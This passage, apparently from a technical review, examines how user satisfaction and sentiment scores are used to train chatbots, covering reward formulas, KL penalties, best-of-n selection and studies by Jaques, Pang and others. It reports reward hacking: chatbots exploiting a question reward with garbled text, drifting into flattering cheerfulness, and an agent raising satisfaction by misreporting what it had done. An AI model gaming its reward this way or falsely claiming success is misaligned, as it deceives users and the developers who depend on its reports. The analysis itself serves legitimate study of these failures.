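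Bodhwani and colleagues present the tutoring result as a replication, but they test it only against a ceiling of 20%, the highest failure rate they think is acceptable for a sound measure. They do not give the failure rate for all the tutoring conversations. If 60% of them ended with a wrong answer, a rating of 8 or more would be a useful sign of success. The result therefore shows that people can be happy with wrong mathematics, but not that their ratings are uninformative.

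### Limits of the result

The customers in the τ²-bench conversations were programs, and the readers who rated the conversations had nothing at stake. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", with a warning that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Since readers were meant to set success aside, it is less surprising that their ratings did not reflect it. A real customer might reconsider after checking the order or opening a parcel with the wrong T-shirt in it.

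Outside readers can also be poor substitutes for users, as the low agreement between annotators and users of the Alexa cooking assistant suggested. In *GAUGE*, language models' scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with readers' ratings, compared with only 0.13 to 0.21 for models predicting the Chinese users' own ratings. Although the tasks differ, validating a satisfaction score against outside readers may make it look more accurate than it is.

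With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could be anywhere from about 42% to 73%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is firmer evidence. It was −0.15, with a plausible range of about −0.30 to 0.01, which all but rules out a positive link in this sample.

But the sample was unusual, because it included versions of one model that the researchers had deliberately impaired. Three had tight limits on the length of their replies, so they broke off in the middle of a sentence or an action. Readers noticed these failures in the text and gave the three versions 2.9 on average, compared with 4.2 for the working versions. A fourth version had to stop after a few steps. It completed no tasks, yet readers gave it 4.6, apparently because everything it wrote before stopping looked helpful.

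Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success, but some of their figures suggest it carries a little. In a set of retail tests with the crippled and working versions, 68% of all conversations failed, compared with 53% of those that satisfied the model playing the customer. With a different model in that role, the figures were 79% and 70%. It is safer to conclude that satisfaction is a weak sign of success, and can be useless when failures are hidden from the customer.

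Much of the variation in satisfaction came from the customers. The simulated customers had six personalities, and the imitation shopper's average rating ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 depending on the personality. Anxious customers and sceptical bargain-hunters had the same success rate, 38%, but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. A developer comparing satisfaction between two groups of users could easily mistake a difference in temperament for a difference in service.

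Success does not guarantee satisfaction either. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which also used simulated users, 43.8% of the conversations that completed the task left some user need at least partly unmet, such as a request for a short recommendation. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operated a computer for simulated users, satisfaction on certain failed tasks was higher when the agent misreported what it had done. The second result is more worrying for anyone who trains on satisfaction, because an agent could raise its score by falsely claiming success.

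### Single conversations and whole systems

The policy-aware judge was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its average grades put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The imitation shopper's average satisfaction ratings also tracked success, even though its ratings of single conversations were close to useless. The averages that Bodhwani and colleagues publish for each agent give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between the two.

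The agents' task completion rates ranged from 28% to 87%. Weak models tend to give confused, clumsy replies as well as fail at tasks, and over many conversations this lowers their average ratings. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between people's satisfaction with voice assistants and the share of task steps that the assistants completed. That correlation appears to be between averages for whole systems, so it is consistent with weak links at the level of single conversations, such as the link between task completion and ratings among users of the Alexa cooking assistant.

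The rankings are much less reliable for similar models, which are what developers usually compare. When two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the policy-aware judge preferred the worse one in 31% of cases, compared with under 1% for pairs that were further apart. Satisfaction ratings can misrank models even when the difference in success is large. The imitation shopper gave Qwen3-235B a slightly higher average rating than GPT-5.4 (5.68 against 5.56), although Qwen completed 57% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77%.

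### What users notice and models miss

Users' reactions still have some value. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback contains information that language models cannot detect on their own, because models repaired far more faulty replies when given the user's complaint. They also tested how much of the complaint a model needs, which matters for classifiers because a negative sentiment score preserves almost none of its content.

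In one experiment, researchers damaged good replies on purpose and wrote three kinds of feedback. One explained how to fix the fault, one only named the fault, and one only told the model that the reply was wrong. The smaller model repaired 49% of the replies without feedback, 60% when told only that the reply was wrong, 66% when told the fault, and 81% when told how to fix it. Telling the model only that the reply was wrong therefore produced about a third of the improvement that explaining the fix did. That feedback was always correct in this experiment, whereas many of a classifier's negative labels are mistaken.

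Many real complaints express one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Although such a complaint is good evidence that the user is dissatisfied, it is poor evidence that the reply was bad. The experiments left out positive feedback, so they provide no evidence for rewarding a model when users thank it.

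Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for evidence outside the text by recording the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots and tracking their gaze through webcams. The workers saw replies from two chatbots side by side and chose the better one. Across 695 pairs, reward models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on replies they liked and to read them to the end.

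Part of that gain is probably an artefact, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all 695 pairs, including those on which they then tested the model. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movements mattered more than gaze, because readers have to move the mouse to scroll through a long reply.

They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the results on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from text alone raised the grade by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but reduced the improvement to 0.19, so a better predictor of preferences did not always produce a better model.

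In a small check with 30 prompts and one of the models, human raters' average score fell by 0.41 after training on text-based predictions and rose by 0.38 after training with mouse and gaze data. Automated grading showed the same improvement in both cases. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, but the result fits the claim by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that automated judges miss some of what people notice.

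Mouse data still measures preference, not correctness. The workers had picked topics they wanted to know more about, and Chang and colleagues note that the chatbots rarely made errors that such users would notice. A worker lingering over a clear, confident explanation makes the same mouse movements whether it is true or false.

### Noise and bias

A weak correlation can still be useful to a developer who has many conversations, provided the errors are random. Suppose version A of a chatbot satisfies users slightly more than version B, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much satisfaction varies between conversations). If the developer could observe satisfaction directly, about 1,600 conversations with each version would normally be enough to tell the difference from chance. With a score that correlates at 0.2 with satisfaction, the developer would need 1/0.2², or 25, times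 as many. That is 40,000 conversations with each version, which a popular chatbot has in very little time. With a correlation of 0.65, the developer would need fewer than 4,000.

Random errors of this kind are noise. Bias is an error that keeps pushing the score in the same direction. When a developer compares two versions, the average difference in their scores approaches

difference in score = r × d + b

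Here r is the correlation between score and satisfaction, d is the real difference in satisfaction, and b is the difference in bias, with all differences measured in standard deviations. In the example, r × d is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 in favour of version A. If version B ends its replies with a friendly line that draws more thanks without making anyone more satisfied, and this raises its score by 0.03, version B leads by 0.01. Collecting more conversations will not remove this bias, and will only make the developer more certain that version B is better, even though its users are less satisfied.

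Averaging several judges isn't necessarily more accurate than using one. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the grades of four language models to try to rank similar agents more accurately. The average got 27 of 87 close pairs wrong, as many as the best single judge, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Adding more users doesn't help either when none of them can see the fault, such as a wrong total that they all thank the chatbot for.

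Some biases do cancel in a comparison. If a developer assigns users to the two versions at random, each version gets a similar mix of anxious people, generous raters and speakers of a dialect that the classifier scores wrongly. Those biases would distort an estimate of overall satisfaction, as would the choice of who gives a rating. In Hong and Potteiger's data, average satisfaction was 3.62 for the conversations that customers had rated and 2.91 for all conversations. Both problems would distort a comparison between versions less, unless the versions affect who responds or how the classifier scores the responses.

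Random assignment does not remove biases that come from the replies, such as those caused by a friendly closing line or a false report of success. Training can increase these biases because it changes the replies in whatever way raises the score.

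## How the score is used to train a language model

A classifier scores the user's messages, so to train the chatbot on those scores, a developer has to credit each one to an earlier chatbot reply. The developer usually also has to estimate scores for replies that no user has seen.

### From the user's message back to the reply

Suppose a user answers a chatbot's reply. The developer scores the user's message and uses that score as the reward for the reply just before it. This rule treats every message as a reaction to the latest reply, but the user may be reacting to something earlier. If the user has just discovered that the chatbot deleted a file three replies ago, their angry message lowers the reward for the latest reply, even if that reply was helpful.

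The developer must also decide how to share the reward among the reply's tokens, because a language model chooses them one at a time. Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, trained an early chatbot on users' predicted sentiment with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that gives all the tokens in a reply the same reward. It minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ (R − bᵢ) log P(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, P(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave token i, and R is the reward for the whole reply. The baseline bᵢ is an estimate, made at token i, of the reward the reply will get. Training makes a reply more probable if its reward is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. If the website owner from the earlier example thanks the chatbot, training makes the faulty DELETE command more probable along with every polite word around it. The method can separate the command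 from the polite words only over many conversations, in which some words precede thanks more often than others.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes a finer division that uses the content of the message and needs no sentiment score. The model computes the probability of each token in its reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message, o, added to the prompt:

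credit for token i = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍before i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍before i₎)]

Here π is the model, x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. In the exchange about whether water is wet, the complaint "YES or NO only" makes the words after "YES" less probable, so they get negative credit. If the probability of a word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its credit is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the next message is on an unrelated topic, the probabilities hardly change and the credit stays near zero.

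### Why a reward model replaces the user

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on replies it has just written, and the model changes at every step. Logs contain user reactions only to replies that earlier versions sent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta of about 10,000 steps, each with 128 examples and four candidate replies per example. No user was present to react to these roughly five million replies.

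The reward model has to predict the score of the user's next message without seeing it, which is much harder than classifying the message. Shin and colleagues' sentiment classifier, which read the message, was about 91% accurate. Their predictor matched the classifier's labels about 71% of the time. Because it was trained on those labels, it also learned some of the classifier's mistakes. If the labels are simply positive or negative and the two models' errors are independent, the predictions match the user's real sentiment about 67% of the time (0.71 × 0.91 + 0.29 × 0.09). The real figure may be lower because the classifier was trained on film reviews and descriptions of emotional situations, not on chat.

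Pang, Roller and colleagues built similar predictors from 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). In one version, they labelled a reply "good" if the user's next message expressed joy and had at least five words. They added the length rule because classifiers struggle with very short messages, but it gives a reply followed by "Perfect, thanks!" the same label as one followed by an insult. They also tried to predict whether the next message would express anger or disgust, and gave up when accuracy reached only about 55%. Even a perfect anger classifier would make a poor reward here, because the conversation and the reply reveal too little about whether anger will follow.

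### The common objective

A developer who trained only for predicted reward would give the model no reason to keep its other abilities, or even to write normal sentences. Most methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe the following objective as the core of many of them:

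maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward for replies that the trained model writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over replies y written by π

The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours replies that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence reduces the reward. In practice, developers usually subtract β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from the reward of each reply and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

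The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this policy π*, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the trained model π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model ends 10% of its replies with a compliment. The reward model predicts a score of 0.6 for those replies and 0.3 for the rest, and the replies are otherwise equally good.

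| β | Replies with a compliment | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 10% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2.15 |

The penalty limits how far the model moves, but the score alone determines which replies it moves towards. If the score slightly favours compliments, lowering β makes the model include them in nearly every reply. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

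### Choosing a style or a reply

A developer can use the score without changing the language model. *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation* (Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for assistive robots that chooses between two instructions for GPT-4, one for neutral replies and one for enthusiastic ones. This choice is a bandit problem, in which the program has to try each option often enough to learn how well it works, while mostly using the one that seems best.

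The robot estimates the user's emotions from signals such as facial expression, heart rate or posture, and averages how positive they are over the turn. If the average is at least as high as in the previous turn, the program records a success for the style it used. Otherwise, it records a failure. It then chooses the next style by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each style from a Beta distribution, which narrows as that style's successes and failures accumulate, and uses the style with the higher draw. For example, if both counts start at one for each style, and enthusiasm then gains six successes and two failures while neutrality gains two of each, the program would choose enthusiasm about 80% of the time.

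Success depends on the change in mood, so a user who stays equally miserable produces repeated successes, while one who goes from delighted to happy produces a failure. Tamantini and colleagues found that the two instructions changed the tone of GPT-4's replies, but they have not tried the learning procedure on users. The design limits the damage a bad score can do, because the program can only choose between prewritten styles.

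Best-of-n sampling gives the score more influence. The language model writes n replies to the same message, and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Pang and colleagues did this with n = 20 for each of their chatbot's replies and left the language model unchanged. Han and colleagues used n = 4 during training, updated the model on the highest-scoring replies and repeated the process, with a KL penalty.

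The divergence of best-of-n from the starting model has a well-known formula. Suppose that no two replies have the same score, and rank the starting model's replies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One random reply is equally likely to have any rank u, but the best of n has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning replies gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice among the n samples, but it can be far too high when there are few possible replies. In their example, a model has two equally probable outputs, one better than the other. Once the better output has appeared, further samples cannot improve on it, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

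| n | KL by the formula | KL with two equally probable outputs | Average share of the starting model's replies that the winner outscores, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.69 | 95% |

For long replies, which a model rarely repeats word for word, one round with n = 20 therefore moves the output about three times as far as one round with n = 4. But Han and colleagues' system may have moved further in total, because they repeated the selection. If a model learned to imitate its best-of-4 replies perfectly, a second round would equal best-of-16 and a third best-of-64, which has a divergence of 3.17. Their KL penalty and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety would have reduced this movement by an unknown amount.

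KL divergence is also an imperfect way to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it rises steadily during reinforcement learning, which produces more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Two models with a KL of 2 may therefore have been optimised for the score to different degrees.

Within one method, KL gives a limit on what optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified case in which the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that

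average gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons between replies in the training data, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If data is plentiful, the gain is at most 1.13σ for best-of-4 and 2.02σ for best-of-20. With limited data, the second term dominates, and it grows so slowly that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments in which a large reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. But the proof assumes that the comparisons favour the better reply apart from random noise, so it does not cover biased scores, such as those that favour a friendly closing line.

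### Changing the model's probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of replies, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x), which is very expensive to compute, is the same for any two replies to the same prompt, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Given a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training can then minimise

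loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

Chat logs seldom contain suitable pairs, because a user normally sees one reply to each message. A developer can instead have the model write two replies and use the reward model to predict which would draw the happier reaction. The pair records only which reply scored higher, so predicted scores of 0.61 and 0.60 produce the same training example as 0.95 and 0.05. Unless the developer discards the close pairs, differences that are mostly noise count as much as large ones.

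Offline reinforcement learning works from the logs alone, with no new replies and no users during training. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, applied it to 45,179 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. Their model estimates a value Q(s,a) for choosing token a at point s in a conversation, which is the total reward that should follow. The estimates have to satisfy the Bellman equation:

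Q(s,a) = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the immediate reward for the choice, s′ is the next point in the conversation, and the maximum is over the tokens a′ the model could choose there. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Within a reply, the value of each token depends on the value of the next. For the last token, the program adds the user's message to the conversation and uses the value of the first token in the chatbot's next reply, as Jaques and colleagues explained in their 2019 paper. Repeated updates carry rewards backwards along this chain, so a reply can get credit for a reaction several turns later. The simpler rule rewards only the reply just before the message.

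The method's weak point is that it takes the maximum over the estimated values of possible next tokens. The model can choose among 20,000 tokens at each step, and most of them never follow that conversation in the logs, so their values are guesses. The maximum selects the most optimistic guess. A system that could talk to users would try the token and correct its estimate, but an offline system can't. Jaques and colleagues' basic version ended up writing strings of garbled questions.

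To correct this, they ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate, which penalises tokens whose value is uncertain. They also added a KL penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language. Their objective divides the reward by a constant, c, and subtracts the divergence, so c has the same role as β. Before training, they removed messages with profanity, single characters or invalid input so that the chatbot would not learn from them. This removed only 882 pairs, but those with profanity probably included some of the clearest signs of displeasure.

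Online reinforcement learning lets the model learn while people are using it. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads each reply together with the user's next message and scores the reply +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. Because the system uses the user's actual reaction, it doesn't have to predict one. In the tests with personal assistants, the system updated the language model after every 16 samples.

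The judge also checks whether the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". If so, the judge condenses it into a hint, and the system compares the model's token probabilities with and without the hint, much as in the method for the YES-or-NO complaint. A message like "thanks, looks good" supplies a reward but no hint. In the tests, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher with fixed preferences, so the results are weak evidence about real users, whose moods vary for other reasons. Live training also exposes users to each bad update before anyone has checked it.

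### When users do not react

A developer who trains on logged reactions has to decide how to label replies that got no reaction. Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would mark a reply with a heart, labelling replies with a heart 1 and all others 0. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. This multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every reply, so the ranking of replies doesn't change. It also doesn't help the model tell whether a user who left no heart was pleased or annoyed.

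Hearts, like copying, depend on the topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. If the tendency to react depended only on what the user had asked, the reward model could still rank replies to the same request correctly, because all their scores would shrink by the same factor. But training would be uneven, because in topics where users react ten times as often, differences in score would be ten times as large, which is equivalent to making β ten times smaller. When the tendency depends on the reply, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, a reply with a warm goodbye may get a heart when an equally useful reply without one would not.

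Wang and colleagues, in the paper on copied replies, propose a statistical correction. They write the observed reaction as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on their opinion. Only a user who likes the reply and is disposed to act copies it, so Y = 1. An uncopied reply belongs to one of three groups: liked by a user who does not act, disliked by a user who would have acted, or disliked by a user who would not. The method trains one network to estimate p, the probability that the user likes a reply, and another to estimate q, the probability that the user is disposed to act. Apart from a small constant that stabilises the calculation, the probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is then

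P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose p is 0.7. For a factual question where q is 0.8, there is a 32% chance that a reply the user didn't copy still pleased them. In a casual chat where q is 0.1, the chance is 68%. Training counts the first reply as 32% liked and 68% disliked, and the second as 68% liked and 32% disliked, instead of counting both as disliked. It alternates between recalculating these weights and updating the two networks.

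Wang and colleagues tested the correction on three public datasets with known ratings, after hiding some of the positive labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | Wang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
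| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Older methods that treat unlabelled examples as possibly positive also achieved most of the improvement over the naive approach. The correction helped most when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies drew a reaction, and 0.10 when 90% did. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, the language model scored 0.77 when trained with the naive reward model, 0.88 with the corrected one, and 0.84 with the best competing method.

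These tests did not reproduce the problem that motivated the method. In the simulation, the chance that a user would act depended on whether they liked the reply, but not on whether it answered a factual question or continued a chat. The "preferences" were ratings of helpfulness, overall quality or harm, and included no cases where real users stayed silent.

A more basic problem is that developers can estimate only the product of p and q from logs. If users copy 7% of a certain kind of reply, they may like 70% of those replies and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 70% of those. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but developers cannot confirm that from the copying data. They could get independent evidence by asking a random sample of silent users for a rating,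 although many would ignore that request too.

The method would need modifying for sentiment scores, because a user's message can be positive, negative or absent. It also assumes that every observed reaction is a sincere sign of approval. If a classifier labelled "Great, it deleted my file again" as positive, it would violate this assumption, and the method's correction would treat the deletion as a certain success.

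## Chatbots trained on users' expressed feelings

Several teams have trained dialogue systems on the feelings or opinions that users expressed. The experiments from 2018 to 2023 are dated because their chatbots were far weaker than current ones, but the researchers compared different rewards directly and saw some of them fail. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use modern language models and draw on more than the tone of a user's message.

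### Sentiment in a bus-information system

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, added callers' sentiment to the reward for a system that gives bus times. The usual reward was 20 points for completing the task, −10 for failing and −1 for each turn along the way. In the new version, a turn in which the caller showed signs of feeling, such as interrupting the system, earned this amount instead of −1:

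−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

The probabilities came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on 50 calls, which contained 253 negative turns, 254 neutral ones and only 10 positive ones.

Shi and Yu used a simulated caller for the reinforcement learning. A program supplied the caller's answers, and the caller's feelings came from recorded calls in which the system had asked the same questions the same number of times. Only 36% of turns had such a match. In the best version, which also penalised repeated questions and interruptions, the share of completed tasks rose from 92.4% to 94.3%, and the conversations became shorter.

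But a version that filled the gaps with randomly chosen turns from other calls already reached 93.8%. The penalty for a clearly negative turn was five points instead of one, so part of the gain may have come from penalising long calls more heavily. A comparison with a larger fixed penalty per turn would have tested this. The reward also had a loophole, since two delighted turns were worth as much as a completed task, but callers were so rarely delighted that the system had little chance to exploit it.

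### Laughter, votes and garbled questions

Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of real people in open conversation. They put more than 40 small chatbots on a website and saved what visitors wrote to them. They had 14,232 exchanges for their 2019 study and 46,061 for their 2020 study. Visitors could also vote individual replies up or down.

In 2020, Jaques and colleagues used these votes to choose among 30 candidate rewards, looking for cues that were stronger around upvoted replies than around downvoted ones. Positive sentiment (as scored by DeepMoji, the emoji-based classifier) and laughter in the user's messages fit this pattern. So did a cheerful tone and a lack of repetition in the chatbot's replies, and similarity between the user's words and the chatbot's. Longer conversations and more specific replies were not associated with upvotes.

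The reward for the main experiment was a weighted sum of eight cues. The user's sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 0.1, so together they made up only a fifth of the reward. Half of the reward depended on the chatbot's text alone. One of the cues in that half rewarded asking questions, which psychologists regard as part of active listening.

To test the trained chatbots, 80 paid workers chatted with them for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings, scoring quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The total in the table is the sum of these five ratings. Votes and reactions are in standard deviations from the average, and "reactions" combines the cues detected automatically in what the workers wrote.

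| Chatbot | Quality | Total | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.30 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with a KL penalty | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Training made people react more warmly to the two chatbots with a KL penalty than to the original, but people also rated those chatbots lower and gave them fewer upvotes. A developer who looked only at the reactions would have ranked the last chatbot in the table highest, although people preferred the original.

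Jaques and colleagues suspect that the logs were too small. The trained chatbots repeated themselves and kept to the few kinds of remark that had drawn good reactions. Their average diversity ratings were 2.65 and 2.30, down from 4.05 before training. Training also lowered the total rating of a better starting chatbot, from 18.59 to at most 14.67.

Plain Q-learning failed more crudely, by exploiting the reward for question words and question marks. With no penalty for departing from ordinary language, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" In one published conversation, the user answered a string of these fragments with "thanks, i appreciate that." A sentiment classifier would have scored that message as positive, so the garbled reply could have been rewarded just because the user was polite.

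The KL penalty kept the sentences plausible, but the chatbots still became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One answered a compliment by saying how excited it was to meet new people. Chatbots trained only to make users laugh also became very supportive and cheerful.

### Which reward gave the best chatbot

The main reward combined eight cues, so its results don't isolate the effect of training on users' feelings. Jaques and colleagues therefore also trained chatbots on one cue at a time, all with the KL penalty. The table covers six of the eight cues.

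| Trained only on | Quality | Total | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's sentiment | 2.60 | 14.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The user's laughter | 2.53 | 14.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 2.53 | 14.53 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 2.43 | 14.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Little repetition by the chatbot | 2.48 | 15.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| A cheerful tone from the chatbot | 1.90 | 12.05 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

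Jaques and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot trained on the user's sentiment was rated highest for quality, but one trained on word similarity came within 0.02 of it, and the margin of error on each rating is about half a point. The chatbot trained to avoid repetition had the highest total. In the 2019 study, which used a different starting chatbot and 90 raters, the chatbot trained on the user's sentiment came first on both quality and total, again with overlapping margins of error. The two studies suggest that sentiment was about as good a training signal as users' votes, which were too rare to teach the chatbot much, but they don't show that it was better.

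Of the eight chatbots, the one trained to sound cheerful drew the warmest reactions but got the lowest total rating. People probably returned its friendliness even though they thought the conversation was poor. A chatbot can therefore raise a user's sentiment score through its own tone, and a developer who rewards the user's sentiment may get some of the same behaviour.

The chatbots were small recurrent networks with about 77 million parameters, and each got only about 40 sets of ratings. The researchers also chose among training stages and reward weights by chatting with the chatbots, so their taste influenced which versions the raters tried. The exact scores are weak evidence about modern language models. The gap between warm reactions and good ratings is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with both starting chatbots.

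### Choosing the reply most likely to bring joy

Pang and colleagues used far more data, 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They labelled each reply as good or bad according to what the user did next. One signal was whether the user wrote back, and another was whether the user's next message had at least 20 words. Others required the next message to have at least five words and be positive or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply alone.

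The classifiers were not very accurate. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the joy classifier was 67.5% accurate. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but abandoned that signal because accuracy never passed 59%.

The researchers then used a version of BlenderBot with about 3 billion parameters to write 20 candidate replies in each of 200 conversations, and kept the one that the classifier scored highest. Five paid workers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary BlenderBot reply, and the majority vote decided the result. The lead in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. GPT-3.5 judged the other properties, and on those simple questions it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

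| Reply chosen for | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | 3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 43.0% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 47.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | 12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 46.0% |
| A positive answer of 5 words or more | 6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
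| A joyful answer of 5 words or more | 9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any answer at all made the chatbot more provocative without making it better. Annoyed users write back too, so a signal that ignores what they write does not distinguish an argument from a good conversation. Selecting for joy instead halved the controversial replies, from 34 to 17 of the 200, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. The increase to 49 when selecting for any answer is more doubtful. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time.

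Controversial replies became less common, but insincere ones did not. Pang and colleagues counted a reply as insincere if it was deceitful, not genuine, or not serious about the conversation. The number of insincere replies rose from 40 to 45, which is well within chance, so there is no good evidence that selecting for joy made the chatbot less sincere. Such an effect is still plausible, since a user may be delighted to hear that a social chatbot shares their hobby, even though the chatbot has no hobbies.

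The 9.5-point lead (73 wins, 54 losses and 73 ties) is also less certain than it looks. Pang and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, which fits a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives about 9%. When workers compared the joyful selection with the replies BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, the lead shrank to 4 points (33% against 29%). A lead that small could easily be due to chance, so some of the improvement may come from choosing carefully among 20 replies, whatever the criterion.

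The question put to the workers also favoured joy. Their instructions defined a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which gave friendlier replies an advantage, and nobody asked them whether the replies were true. The workers also judged single replies in other people's conversations. Pang and colleagues did not put the new versions online to see whether users answered with more joy.

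They point out that fewer controversial replies might also mean fewer serious conversations, such as those about injustice or a bad day. Simple filters may help with the other faults. When they left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the joyful selection's lead rose to 16.8 points.

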